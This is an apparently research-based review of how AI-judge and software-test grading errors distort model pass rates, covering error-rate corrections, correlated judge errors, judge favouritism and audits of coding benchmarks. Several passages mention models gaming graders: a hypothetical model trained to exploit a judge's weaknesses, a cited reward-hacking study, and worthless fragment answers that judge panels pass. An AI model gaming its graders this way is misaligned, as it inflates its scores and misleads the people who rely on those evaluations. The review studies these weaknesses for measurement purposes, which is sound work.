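The judge, its instructions and the evaluated model are the same in every row, and only the subject changes. In engineering, the judge passed 38.3% of Qwen's answers. Correcting this with the error rates from mathematics gives (0.383 + 0.569 − 1)/0.516, or −9%, although the true rate was 38.0%. So Rogan–Gladen still works if only the share of correct responses changes, but a new test set often changes the judge's error rates too.

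### Borrowing error rates from another model

Fiedler mainly asked whether error rates from one model can be applied to another. In one set of simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points and the first model's J was 0.3. As the second model's J rose above 0.3, a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates became increasingly biased. By the time that J reached 0.6, the corrected gap had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw gap.

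Another set of simulations held the difference in J at 0.05 and varied J itself. Coverage of the shared correction was too low even at moderate values of J, and it got worse as J fell. Coverage of PPI++ stayed close to 95% in both sets of simulations because it used labels from each model.

J shrinks the gap between observed rates, so any estimator that uses another model's labels has to divide by J, and a better formula can't avoid this. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when adapted to use another model's labels.

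This can go badly wrong, as it did on the biology questions. Gemma answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The J values mentioned earlier, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, are Mistral Large's. They differ mainly because it passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its raw verdicts gave Gemma 69.9% and Qwen 82.6%, so the order was reversed even before any correction.

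Fiedler then imagined an evaluator who has labels for Qwen, the existing model, but none for Gemma, the newcomer. With Qwen's error rates, the correction gives:

- Gemma: (0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/0.383 = 24.5%
- Qwen: (0.826 + 0.395 − 1)/0.383 = 57.7%

The raw gap was −12.7 points, which was in the wrong direction. The correction divided it by 0.38, giving an estimated gap of −33 points with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. With error rates from Gemma's own answers, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful, though not misleading.

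PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, estimating about +14 points. It produced four intervals for biology, one for each combination of two judges and two label budgets, and three of them did not contain the true gap. All four used the same random split of the questions, so one unlucky split could explain all three misses.

Fiedler compared the models eight times, once for each combination of four subjects and two judges. This table shows how many of the 95% intervals contain the true gap.

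| Method | Labels used | Intervals containing the true gap | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | None | 2 of 8 | 6 to 10 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | One set, all from Qwen | 2 of 8 | 10 to 45 points |
| PPI++ | The same number, half from each model | 7 of 8 | 14 to 19 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | Twice as many | 8 of 8 | 16 to 116 points |
| PPI++ | Twice as many | 6 of 8 | 8 to 11 points |

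Eight comparisons on four sets of questions are too few to measure coverage. But the second and third rows use the same number of labels, and splitting the labels between the models worked far better than taking them all from one model.

The raw verdicts succeeded in two cases, both by luck. In law, Mistral Large scored both models about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled when the models were compared.

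A shared correction can be wrong even when the models pass Fiedler's recommended check for a difference in J. In mathematics, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The true gap between the models was only +0.3 points, but the shared correction estimated it at −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Fiedler attributes about 5.4 points of the error to the borrowed rates. Even with 430 labels for each model, the check couldn't reliably detect a difference in J large enough to make one model falsely appear better.

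Lee and colleagues' proof is compatible with Fiedler's results because it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and in Fiedler's data they often didn't. Checking that assumption requires the same labels that PPI++ would use, so evaluators have little reason to share error rates unless they have already found them stable across many similar models and tests.

### Certifying models on comments and chatbot responses

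Feng and colleagues tested release decisions, so they measured how often each method made the wrong decision rather than measuring coverage and width. On two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, small Qwen and LLaMA models classified comments as toxic or hateful, and a classification counted as a failure if it disagreed with the human label. On SafeRLHF, a response from the chatbot Alpaca-7B counted as a failure if annotators had marked it as unsafe. The four judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues drew new samples 1,000 times and tried failure-rate limits from 1% to 99%.

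All the methods kept wrongful certification at about the intended 5%. They differed in how often they refused to certify a model that met the limit. Feng and colleagues' test, which estimates the judge's error rates, made this mistake much less often than a test using the labels alone when the judge was reliable. It also had an advantage when the evaluated model was weak. With poor judges, the labels-only test did better, and tests based on PPI had their clearest lead over Feng and colleagues' test.

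In simulations with a 25% limit, 100 labels and 10,000 judged responses, the judge caught 95% of failures. It helped a lot when it wrongly flagged 5% of proper responses, but at 50% it did only as well as the labels alone, or worse. For a model with a true failure rate of 15%, Feng and colleagues' formula implies that the judge stops helping when it wrongly flags about 12% of proper responses.

The judge loses much of its potential value because the evaluator has to estimate its error rates. For example, with the same limit and sample sizes, a judge might catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of proper responses. If the evaluator knew these rates exactly, a model with a failure rate below about 24.1% would pass more than half the time. If the evaluator estimated them from 100 labels, of which 20 are failures, that cutoff would fall to about 18.7%. Using the labels alone, the cutoff would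 be about 17.9%, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts raises it by less than one percentage point.

Feng and colleagues found that outside knowledge can recover some of the loss. An evaluator who is sure that the judge's error rates lie within certain bounds can restrict the estimates to those bounds, which helps most with fewer than 50 labels. If the bounds are wrong, the test may certify unsafe models too often.

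A test's result can depend heavily on a small labelled subset. In one example, a classifier should have failed because it was wrong on 41% of tweets and the limit was 30%. One draw of 25 labelled tweets contained only three errors, and the test that used the labels alone wrongly certified the classifier. The judge had flagged 43.7% of the large sample, and the test that used its verdicts correctly did not certify the classifier.

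In another draw, the judge wrongly flagged nine of the 17 tweets that the classifier had labelled correctly. The evaluator therefore expected many false alarms, and the judge-based test wrongly certified the classifier. The evaluator could have caught this error by checking the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate, which was −17%. The estimate was negative because the judge flagged only 44.7% of the large sample, less than its estimated false-alarm rate of 52.9%. An evaluator who gets an impossible estimate should collect more labels before making a decision.

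### Few labels saved, and no one gaming the judge

All four studies found that judges' error rates are too large to ignore, and where researchers compared PPI++ with Rogan–Gladen, PPI++ was more precise. The studies also suggest that current judges reduce the number of labels needed only slightly. In Fiedler's data, the PPI++ intervals for Gemma's pass rate were 7 to 10 points wide with the full set of labels, while the standard formula applied to the labels alone would have given intervals 8 to 11 points wide. The largest improvement, which came with Gemma 4 31B judging mathematics, is equivalent to having about a third more labels. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' proof that a judge no better than the evaluated model can at most halve the number of labels needed.

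These tests treat the human labels as correct. A Chatbot Arena label records one visitor's preference, and another visitor might have voted differently. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and Feng and colleagues warn that safety labels are often disputed.

Fiedler's answer key avoids disagreement, but it recorded only whether the final letter was right, while the judges had to decide whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient. A judge was therefore counted as wrong if it rejected a lucky guess because the reasoning was bad. Both judges rejected 25.4% of Gemma's correct biology answers, so part of the problem may have been how Gemma explained its answers.

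The researchers also chose the labelled subsets at random, and no one trained a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Such a model would receive more false passes. Human labels on a random sample of its outputs would still correct for them, but error rates borrowed from an older model would leave much of the inflation in its score.

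## Measurements of errors that AI judges share

Kohli measured how much the mistakes of AI judges overlap by testing nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

### Nine judges on questions that 100 people answered

The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and 100 people had already answered each question. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated.

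On MNLI the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula given earlier the nine judges carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. To measure how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated nine voters that erred independently. Each simulated voter mistook one answer for another at the same rates as the judge it stood in for, with separate rates for questions on which people agreed well, moderately or poorly.

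| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of majority vote, simulated independent voters | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of majority vote, the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. That is an error rate of 9%, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

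Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and raising the randomness setting barely changed the correlation between the judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Two judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

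### Ambiguous questions and doubtful labels

Some of this correlation may come from ambiguity in the questions. At least 80% of people agreed on the answer to only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. Of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third, and on 22 no answer was chosen by half the people. A judge that disagrees with the most common human answer on such a question isn't clearly wrong.

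Doubtful labels can also make independent judges look correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove for numerical scores that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. The same happens with pass/fail verdicts. Suppose each judge errs independently on 10% of responses, and the labels are wrong on 10%, independently of the judges. Each judge then disagrees with the label on 18% of responses, and two judges both disagree with it on 9% (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²). The measured correlation is (0.09 − 0.18²)/(0.18 × 0.82) = 0.39. Nine such judges would appear to be worth only 2.2 independent ones, as on MNLI.

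Doubtful labels don't seem to be the whole explanation. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 questions with clear human agreement, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

The choice of labellers can matter as much as noise in their labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, so much of the judge's measured error depends on which group's ratings are treated as correct.

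Kohli's measure of difficulty is also coarse. Accounting for three levels of human disagreement in the simulated voters explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Ten levels explained 13.5%, and between 66% and 87% remained unexplained across the datasets. A finer measure might explain more, since a question can be easy for people and hard for every model. For a pass rate, though, the cause of shared failures hardly matters, because voting can't correct them.

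Human answers give a fairer benchmark than perfect independence. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten answers per question from the human results, and found effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three datasets. The draws were independent, so the errors were correlated only because people agreed more on some questions than on others. For panels of nine, the effective numbers would be about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. The AI judges fall well short of these figures, but by much less than they fall short of nine. On AlphaNLI, the simulated people's errors had a correlation of about 0.16, about half the AI judges' 0.33.

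Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared each verdict with the full spread of human answers instead of a single correct answer. They used the same three datasets and 32 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Using the full spread roughly halved their measure of similarity between judges' errors, so reducing 100 human answers to one label does exaggerate the dependence between judges, but much of it remained. The panel's answers matched the human spread only as closely as the answers of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges, no more than the original nine were.

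### Hundreds of models, and other tasks

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

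These percentages aren't comparable with Kohli's correlations, which measure whether two judges are wrong on the same questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages also depend partly on the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for company and architecture, which suggests that better judges won't necessarily be more independent.

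Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The resulting error in a model's pass rate is:

observed rate − true rate = (share where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%. Both are wrong on 15%, including 9% where they give the same wrong answer, and the model is right and the judge wrong on another 5%. The observed rate is 60 + 9 − 5 = 64%. A model that is right on 90% might give the same wrong answer as the judge on 5% and be right where the judge is wrong on 12%, for an observed rate of 90 + 5 − 12 = 83%. In the leaderboard data, judges likewise overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

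Shared errors also limit the benefit of voting on other tasks. In the 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kim (2026) found in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* that three-model votes beat their strongest member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations on three benchmarks.

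A panel can outperform its best judge even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimated that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. An evaluator also needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best.

Which judges are on a panel can matter more than how many there are. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two in each with less accurate models whose errors were less similar. This raised their measure of the panel's effective size by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

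### Judges that favour related models

If a Qwen judge often prefers Qwen's answers, it may be biased, or the answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by comparing how different judges treated the same model's answers. The study used four families of open models, and no judge graded its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The differences for Llama, Yi and Gemma were 3.4, 7.6 and 8.4 points.

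Simply comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others would have been misleading. That comparison gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

The favouritism remained when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human judgments of quality. Familiarity may be part of the cause. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%.

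Other studies disagree about which families of judges favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Judges may also favour models outside their own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that every judge it tested gave higher scores to models that were more similar to itself. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found bias towards models trained on text written by a model related to the judge. The average bias score was 8.9% when that model and the judge belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they belonged to different series.

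A panel dilutes favouritism only if few of its judges are related to the model being graded. With the average difference of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found, one related judge among nine would raise a model's average support by 0.7 points and three would raise it by 2.2, while a rival with no related judges would gain nothing.

### Whether better aggregation helps

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the nine judges' verdicts differently. The best stable result came from the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the shortfall. The algorithm did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires trusted labels, gained at most 0.2 points. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on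 AlphaNLI.

CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues that models shared causes of error, has a reported error reduction of up to 26.8%. This does not necessarily contradict the finding above, because the figure measures the fall in the average distance between the panel's scores and the reference scores on UltraFeedback. That distance was 0.851 with majority voting, 0.686 with simple averaging and 0.623 with CARE, so CARE's improvement over simple averaging is 9%.

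The studies are easier to compare on CARE's six datasets with two possible verdicts. There, the version of CARE designed for such verdicts made 10% to 54% fewer errors than majority voting, and it beat every older method on five of the six. These gains are larger than the Dawid–Skene gain on AlphaNLI, a 7% reduction in errors (from 11.3% to 10.5% of questions).

The judges were also very different. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, which may have had cruder biases that were easier to remove. Kohli did not run CARE, but argued that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from judges worth about 2.2. Balasubramanian and colleagues showed that a rule can detect some shared errors if we know how the judges' errors depend on each other, so Kohli's argument is not a proof. But Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't identify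 an error common to all of them without further assumptions, and CARE's assumption that the strongest shared signal is quality may fail.

### Accuracy per item and accuracy of the rate

Kohli's shortfalls and CARE's gains both describe accuracy on individual items. A pass rate requires only the right total, and its error is the share of false passes minus the share of false fails. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats getting each item right and getting the total right as separate goals. Software that blocks toxic comments has to classify each comment correctly, but an estimate of how many comments are toxic can be right even if many are misclassified.

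The table compares hypothetical panels of three judges grading 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct. In panel A, every judge wrongly passes the same 100 incorrect responses and wrongly fails the same 100 correct ones. In panel B, every judge wrongly passes the same 60 incorrect responses and makes no other errors. A third panel has the same error rates as panel A, but its judges err independently. The last column assumes that the judges keep their error rates when they grade a model with a true pass rate of 80%.

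| Majority vote of three judges | Accuracy per item, true rate 60% | Observed rate, true rate 60% | Observed rate, true rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, shared errors | 80.0% | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| Panel A, independent errors | 89.3% | 61.8% | 77.2% |
| Panel B, shared false passes | 94.0% | 66.0% | 83.0% |

For the first model, the least accurate panel gives exactly the right pass rate. Making panel A's errors independent improves its verdicts but worsens its estimate of the pass rate, because voting then removes more false fails than false passes. For the second model, panel A's estimate is 8.3 points too low, because this model gives more correct responses that the panel can wrongly fail and fewer incorrect ones that it can wrongly pass.

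High agreement between an AI judge and people doesn't guarantee a valid comparison of models. In simulations with rating scales, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that the risk of detecting a difference that didn't exist was often greatest when this agreement was 0.80 to 0.90.

We can calculate how well errors cancelled in a real panel from the figures reported by Li and colleagues. On MNLI, the average squared distance between the panel's answers and the human answers was 0.197 per question. A constant offset, which doesn't cancel when we add up the questions, accounted for 11.3% of this. The panel's overall shares of the three answers were therefore a distance of √(0.113 × 0.197) = 0.149 from the human shares, so the largest error in any share was 10 to 12 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 5 points on SNLI and only half a point on AlphaNLI.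 Yet the effective number of graders was close to two on all three datasets, so it is a poor guide to how far off a rate will be. AlphaNLI is a favourable case, because its two answers are "1" and "2" and judges have little reason to prefer either.

There is often a reason for errors in pass/fail verdicts to go one way. Zhao and colleagues showed judges worthless answers containing only a fragment, such as "Thought process:" or a semicolon, along with the correct answer. The majority vote passed 44% to 67% of the worthless answers, depending on the fragment. CARE reduced this to zero for two of the six fragments but still passed 37% to 50% of the answers containing the other four. These errors are all false passes, so they don't cancel out.

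Even on ordinary answers, AI judges can share errors, both accepting wrong answers and rejecting valid ones. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two AI judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each judge also rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had marked as simply correct. These judges would wrongly fail more answers from a model that often finds unexpected but valid solutions, and wrongly pass more from a model whose wrong answers are convincing.

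## Audits of coding benchmarks in use

Most coding benchmarks grade answers with software tests instead of AI judges. Writing style and length don't affect a test's result, and a test nearly always gives the same result on the same code. But a badly written test is wrong in the same way each time, for every model that attempts the task. In 2026, several groups checked how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that AI companies quote when they launch models.

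Both benchmarks use problems that programmers have already solved in real software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass every one of a set of hidden tests, which check that it solves the problem and doesn't break anything else. The original programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix.

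### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions and discarded 68.3% overall. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

Even so, many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

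- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description left open. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A patch that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original patch had fixed three, and the tests checked all three.
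- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the engineers reviewed tasks that o3 kept failing, and tasks whose tests reject correct patches are especially likely to be among those. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the engineers didn't review the other 362. Some of those may have overly strict tests that o3 passed anyway. Others may have tests that are too loose, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks accepted wrong patches.

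If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A score of 80.9% is consistent with any pass rate from 77% to 97% on the other tasks, according to the range formula derived earlier with ε as the share of faulty tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. They gave each task's description and tests to two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged the task if both judges thought the tests would reject some reasonable correct patch. This flagged 117 tasks, or 23.4%. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the judges caught 89.3% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the sound ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction barely changes the estimate, giving (23.4 − 4.3)/(89.3 − 4.3) = 22.5%.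 But the set with known answers contained only clear cases, so the judges' error rates on borderline tasks could be quite different.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

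Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass. Some task descriptions were misleading. The Decoder describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

The best score on the 731 tasks was 80.3%, or 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound. The model passed 338 of the sound tasks, or 70%, if it passed every broken one, but it could also have passed all 482. Its pass rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%. With the researcher's lower count of 200 broken tasks, the range is 73% to 100%.

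By the same arithmetic, the model must have passed at least 587 − 482 = 105 broken tasks. The engineers named loose tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), so loose tests can't explain all of these passes. The model passed at least 36 broken tasks whose main fault either should have made them harder to pass or was of some other kind. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the answers in training.

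Both counts of broken tasks could be too low, because only the 286 flagged tasks got the closer review. If 10% of the other 445 are also broken, the share of broken tasks rises to 40% and the bottom of the range falls from 70% to 67%.

These ranges are too wide to rank the leading models, but they do settle one question. Eight months before the audit, the best score on the public tasks was 23.3%. With 34.1% of tasks broken, that corresponds to a rate of at most 35% on sound tasks. The later rate was at least 70%, so broken tasks can't account for most of the improvement. (Models could still have learned the answers to sound tasks in training.)

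OpenAI has an interest in how people judge coding models. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI announced the audit as it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so the results are hard to check. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 of the same 731 tasks for strict tests alone, close to the engineers' total of 249 for all faults, but without OpenAI's list, nobody outside the company can tell how many tasks both groups flagged.

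### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, together with an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model set-ups attempt each task three times. An AI judge then decided whether each patch really solved the problem. This would give 900 attempts per benchmark, but Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) reports 789 for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE.

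VentureBeat puts false positives (wrong patches that the tests accepted) at 8.5% and false negatives (correct patches that they rejected) at 24% for SWE-Bench Pro. For DeepSWE, the figures are 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's website gives 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro.

The 8.5% and 24% seem more likely to be shares of all attempts than error rates. VentureBeat reports that the tests were wrong on about a third of all attempts and gives a total of 32%, close to the 32.5% that the two figures add up to. Press accounts nevertheless treat them as error rates, meaning that the tests accepted 8.5% of all wrong patches and rejected 24% of all correct ones. In that case, the overall share of wrong verdicts would be a weighted average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%. The reported total doesn't help settle the question, though, if the press got it by adding the two figures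 itself.

Neither reading can hold for the model that scored 80.3%:

- If the figures are shares of all attempts, the tests wrongly failed 24% of the model's attempts. But it failed only 19.7% in total.
- If they are error rates, even a model that solved every task would score only 76%. Applying Rogan–Gladen to the score of 80.3% gives an impossible true rate, (0.803 − 0.085)/(0.915 − 0.24) = 106%.

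Part of the mismatch could come from sampling error. The 789 attempts covered only 30 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to get the same wrong verdict. If the task alone determines whether the verdict is wrong, the sample is equivalent to 30 independent attempts, and the 24% has a standard error of about 8 points instead of 1.5. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of graders gives about 58 independent attempts and a standard error of 5.6 points.

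Still, the tests could have wrongly failed 19.7% of attempts by the model that scored 80.3% only if every attempt they failed was correct. It's more plausible that the tests' error rates differ between models, and that this model writes the kind of patch the tests were written to accept more often than the ten set-ups in the audit did. An evaluator therefore can't use Datacurve's averages to correct a particular model's score.

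Datacurve has an interest in finding that a rival's tests are worse than its own. It has published its data and the record of every attempt, but the reference verdicts came from an AI judge, not people. The judge disagreed with DeepSWE's tests on only about 1.4% of attempts, which suggests that it isn't erratic in general. But Datacurve designed both those tests and the audit, so the tests and the judge could reflect the same assumptions about what counts as correct.

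The audit also doesn't support the claim that SWE-Bench Pro's grading errors hid how far apart the models are. The models' scores spread over 70 points on DeepSWE and about 30 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Noqta concludes that "the models were always that far apart." If the figures are error rates, Youden's J for SWE-Bench Pro's tests is 0.675, which would shrink a 70-point gap to 47 points, not to 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on DeepSWE and 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. False passes would give a model that solved nothing only 8.5%, so Haiku must have solved many SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Much of the extra spread on DeepSWE probably comes from harder tasks, since its original solutions are more than five times as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

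### What maintainers would merge

In a study from March 2026, METR compared test verdicts on SWE-bench Verified with decisions by people responsible for the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the attempts were ones that Epoch AI had already run. (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".)

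The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into its project. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

This adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen formula with the maintainers as graders. If the 47 human patches are all good, the maintainers' sensitivity is 68%. If the maintainers also never accept a bad patch, their specificity is 100%, and the formula reduces to θ = q/sensitivity. If they instead accepted 5% of bad patches, the true rate at a merge rate of 34% would be (0.34 − 0.05)/(0.68 − 0.05) = 46%.

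METR acknowledges that its error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47) = 6.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the results.

| Share of good patches that maintainers accept | Adjusted score for a merge rate of 34% | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
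| 55% | 62% | 16 points |
| 68% | 50% | 24 points |
| 81% | 42% | 30 points |

METR reports an average gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that, before the adjustment, maintainers would have merged about 23%. The other gaps in the last column follow from these rates. The gap stays large throughout, so METR's main finding holds up. METR says that even after the adjustment, maintainers wouldn't merge "roughly half" of the patches that pass the tests. The same arithmetic gives about 42%, with a possible range of 28% to 52%.

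A single model's merge rate is uncertain too. With 95 tasks, an adjusted score of 50% has a margin of about 14 points if the 68% is treated as exact, and about 17 points if its uncertainty is included. An error in the 68% affects comparisons between models less, because it multiplies every model's score by the same factor and can't change their order.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers accept good AI patches as often as good human ones. It applies an error rate measured on human patches to AI patches, and borrowing an error rate in this way caused trouble in Fiedler's data. METR points out that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and accepted those more readily, which would make the adjusted scores for AI patches too low.

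A rejected patch doesn't always mean that the tests were wrong. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but others only for poor code quality. A patch rejected only for its quality may do everything the benchmark asks. It then counts as correct if θ is the share of patches that solve the problem, but as incorrect if θ is the share that a project would accept. The models also couldn't revise their patches after a review, as human programmers usually can.

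### Wrongful failures become more important as models improve

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that well over half of the tasks it audited were faulty.

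With only 27 tasks, a standard exact interval around 3.7% reaches 19%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they probably rejected some AI patches that did solve the problem.

The share of failures that are wrongful also depends on how well the model performs. Suppose faulty tests wrongly fail 10% of every model's responses. A model that scores 40% fails 60% of the time, so a sixth of its failures are wrongful, compared with half for a model that scores 80%. METR studied models released from mid-2024 to late 2025, many of which still failed many tasks because they couldn't do them. OpenAI picked tasks that a fairly strong model kept failing, so a larger share of those tasks had faulty tests.

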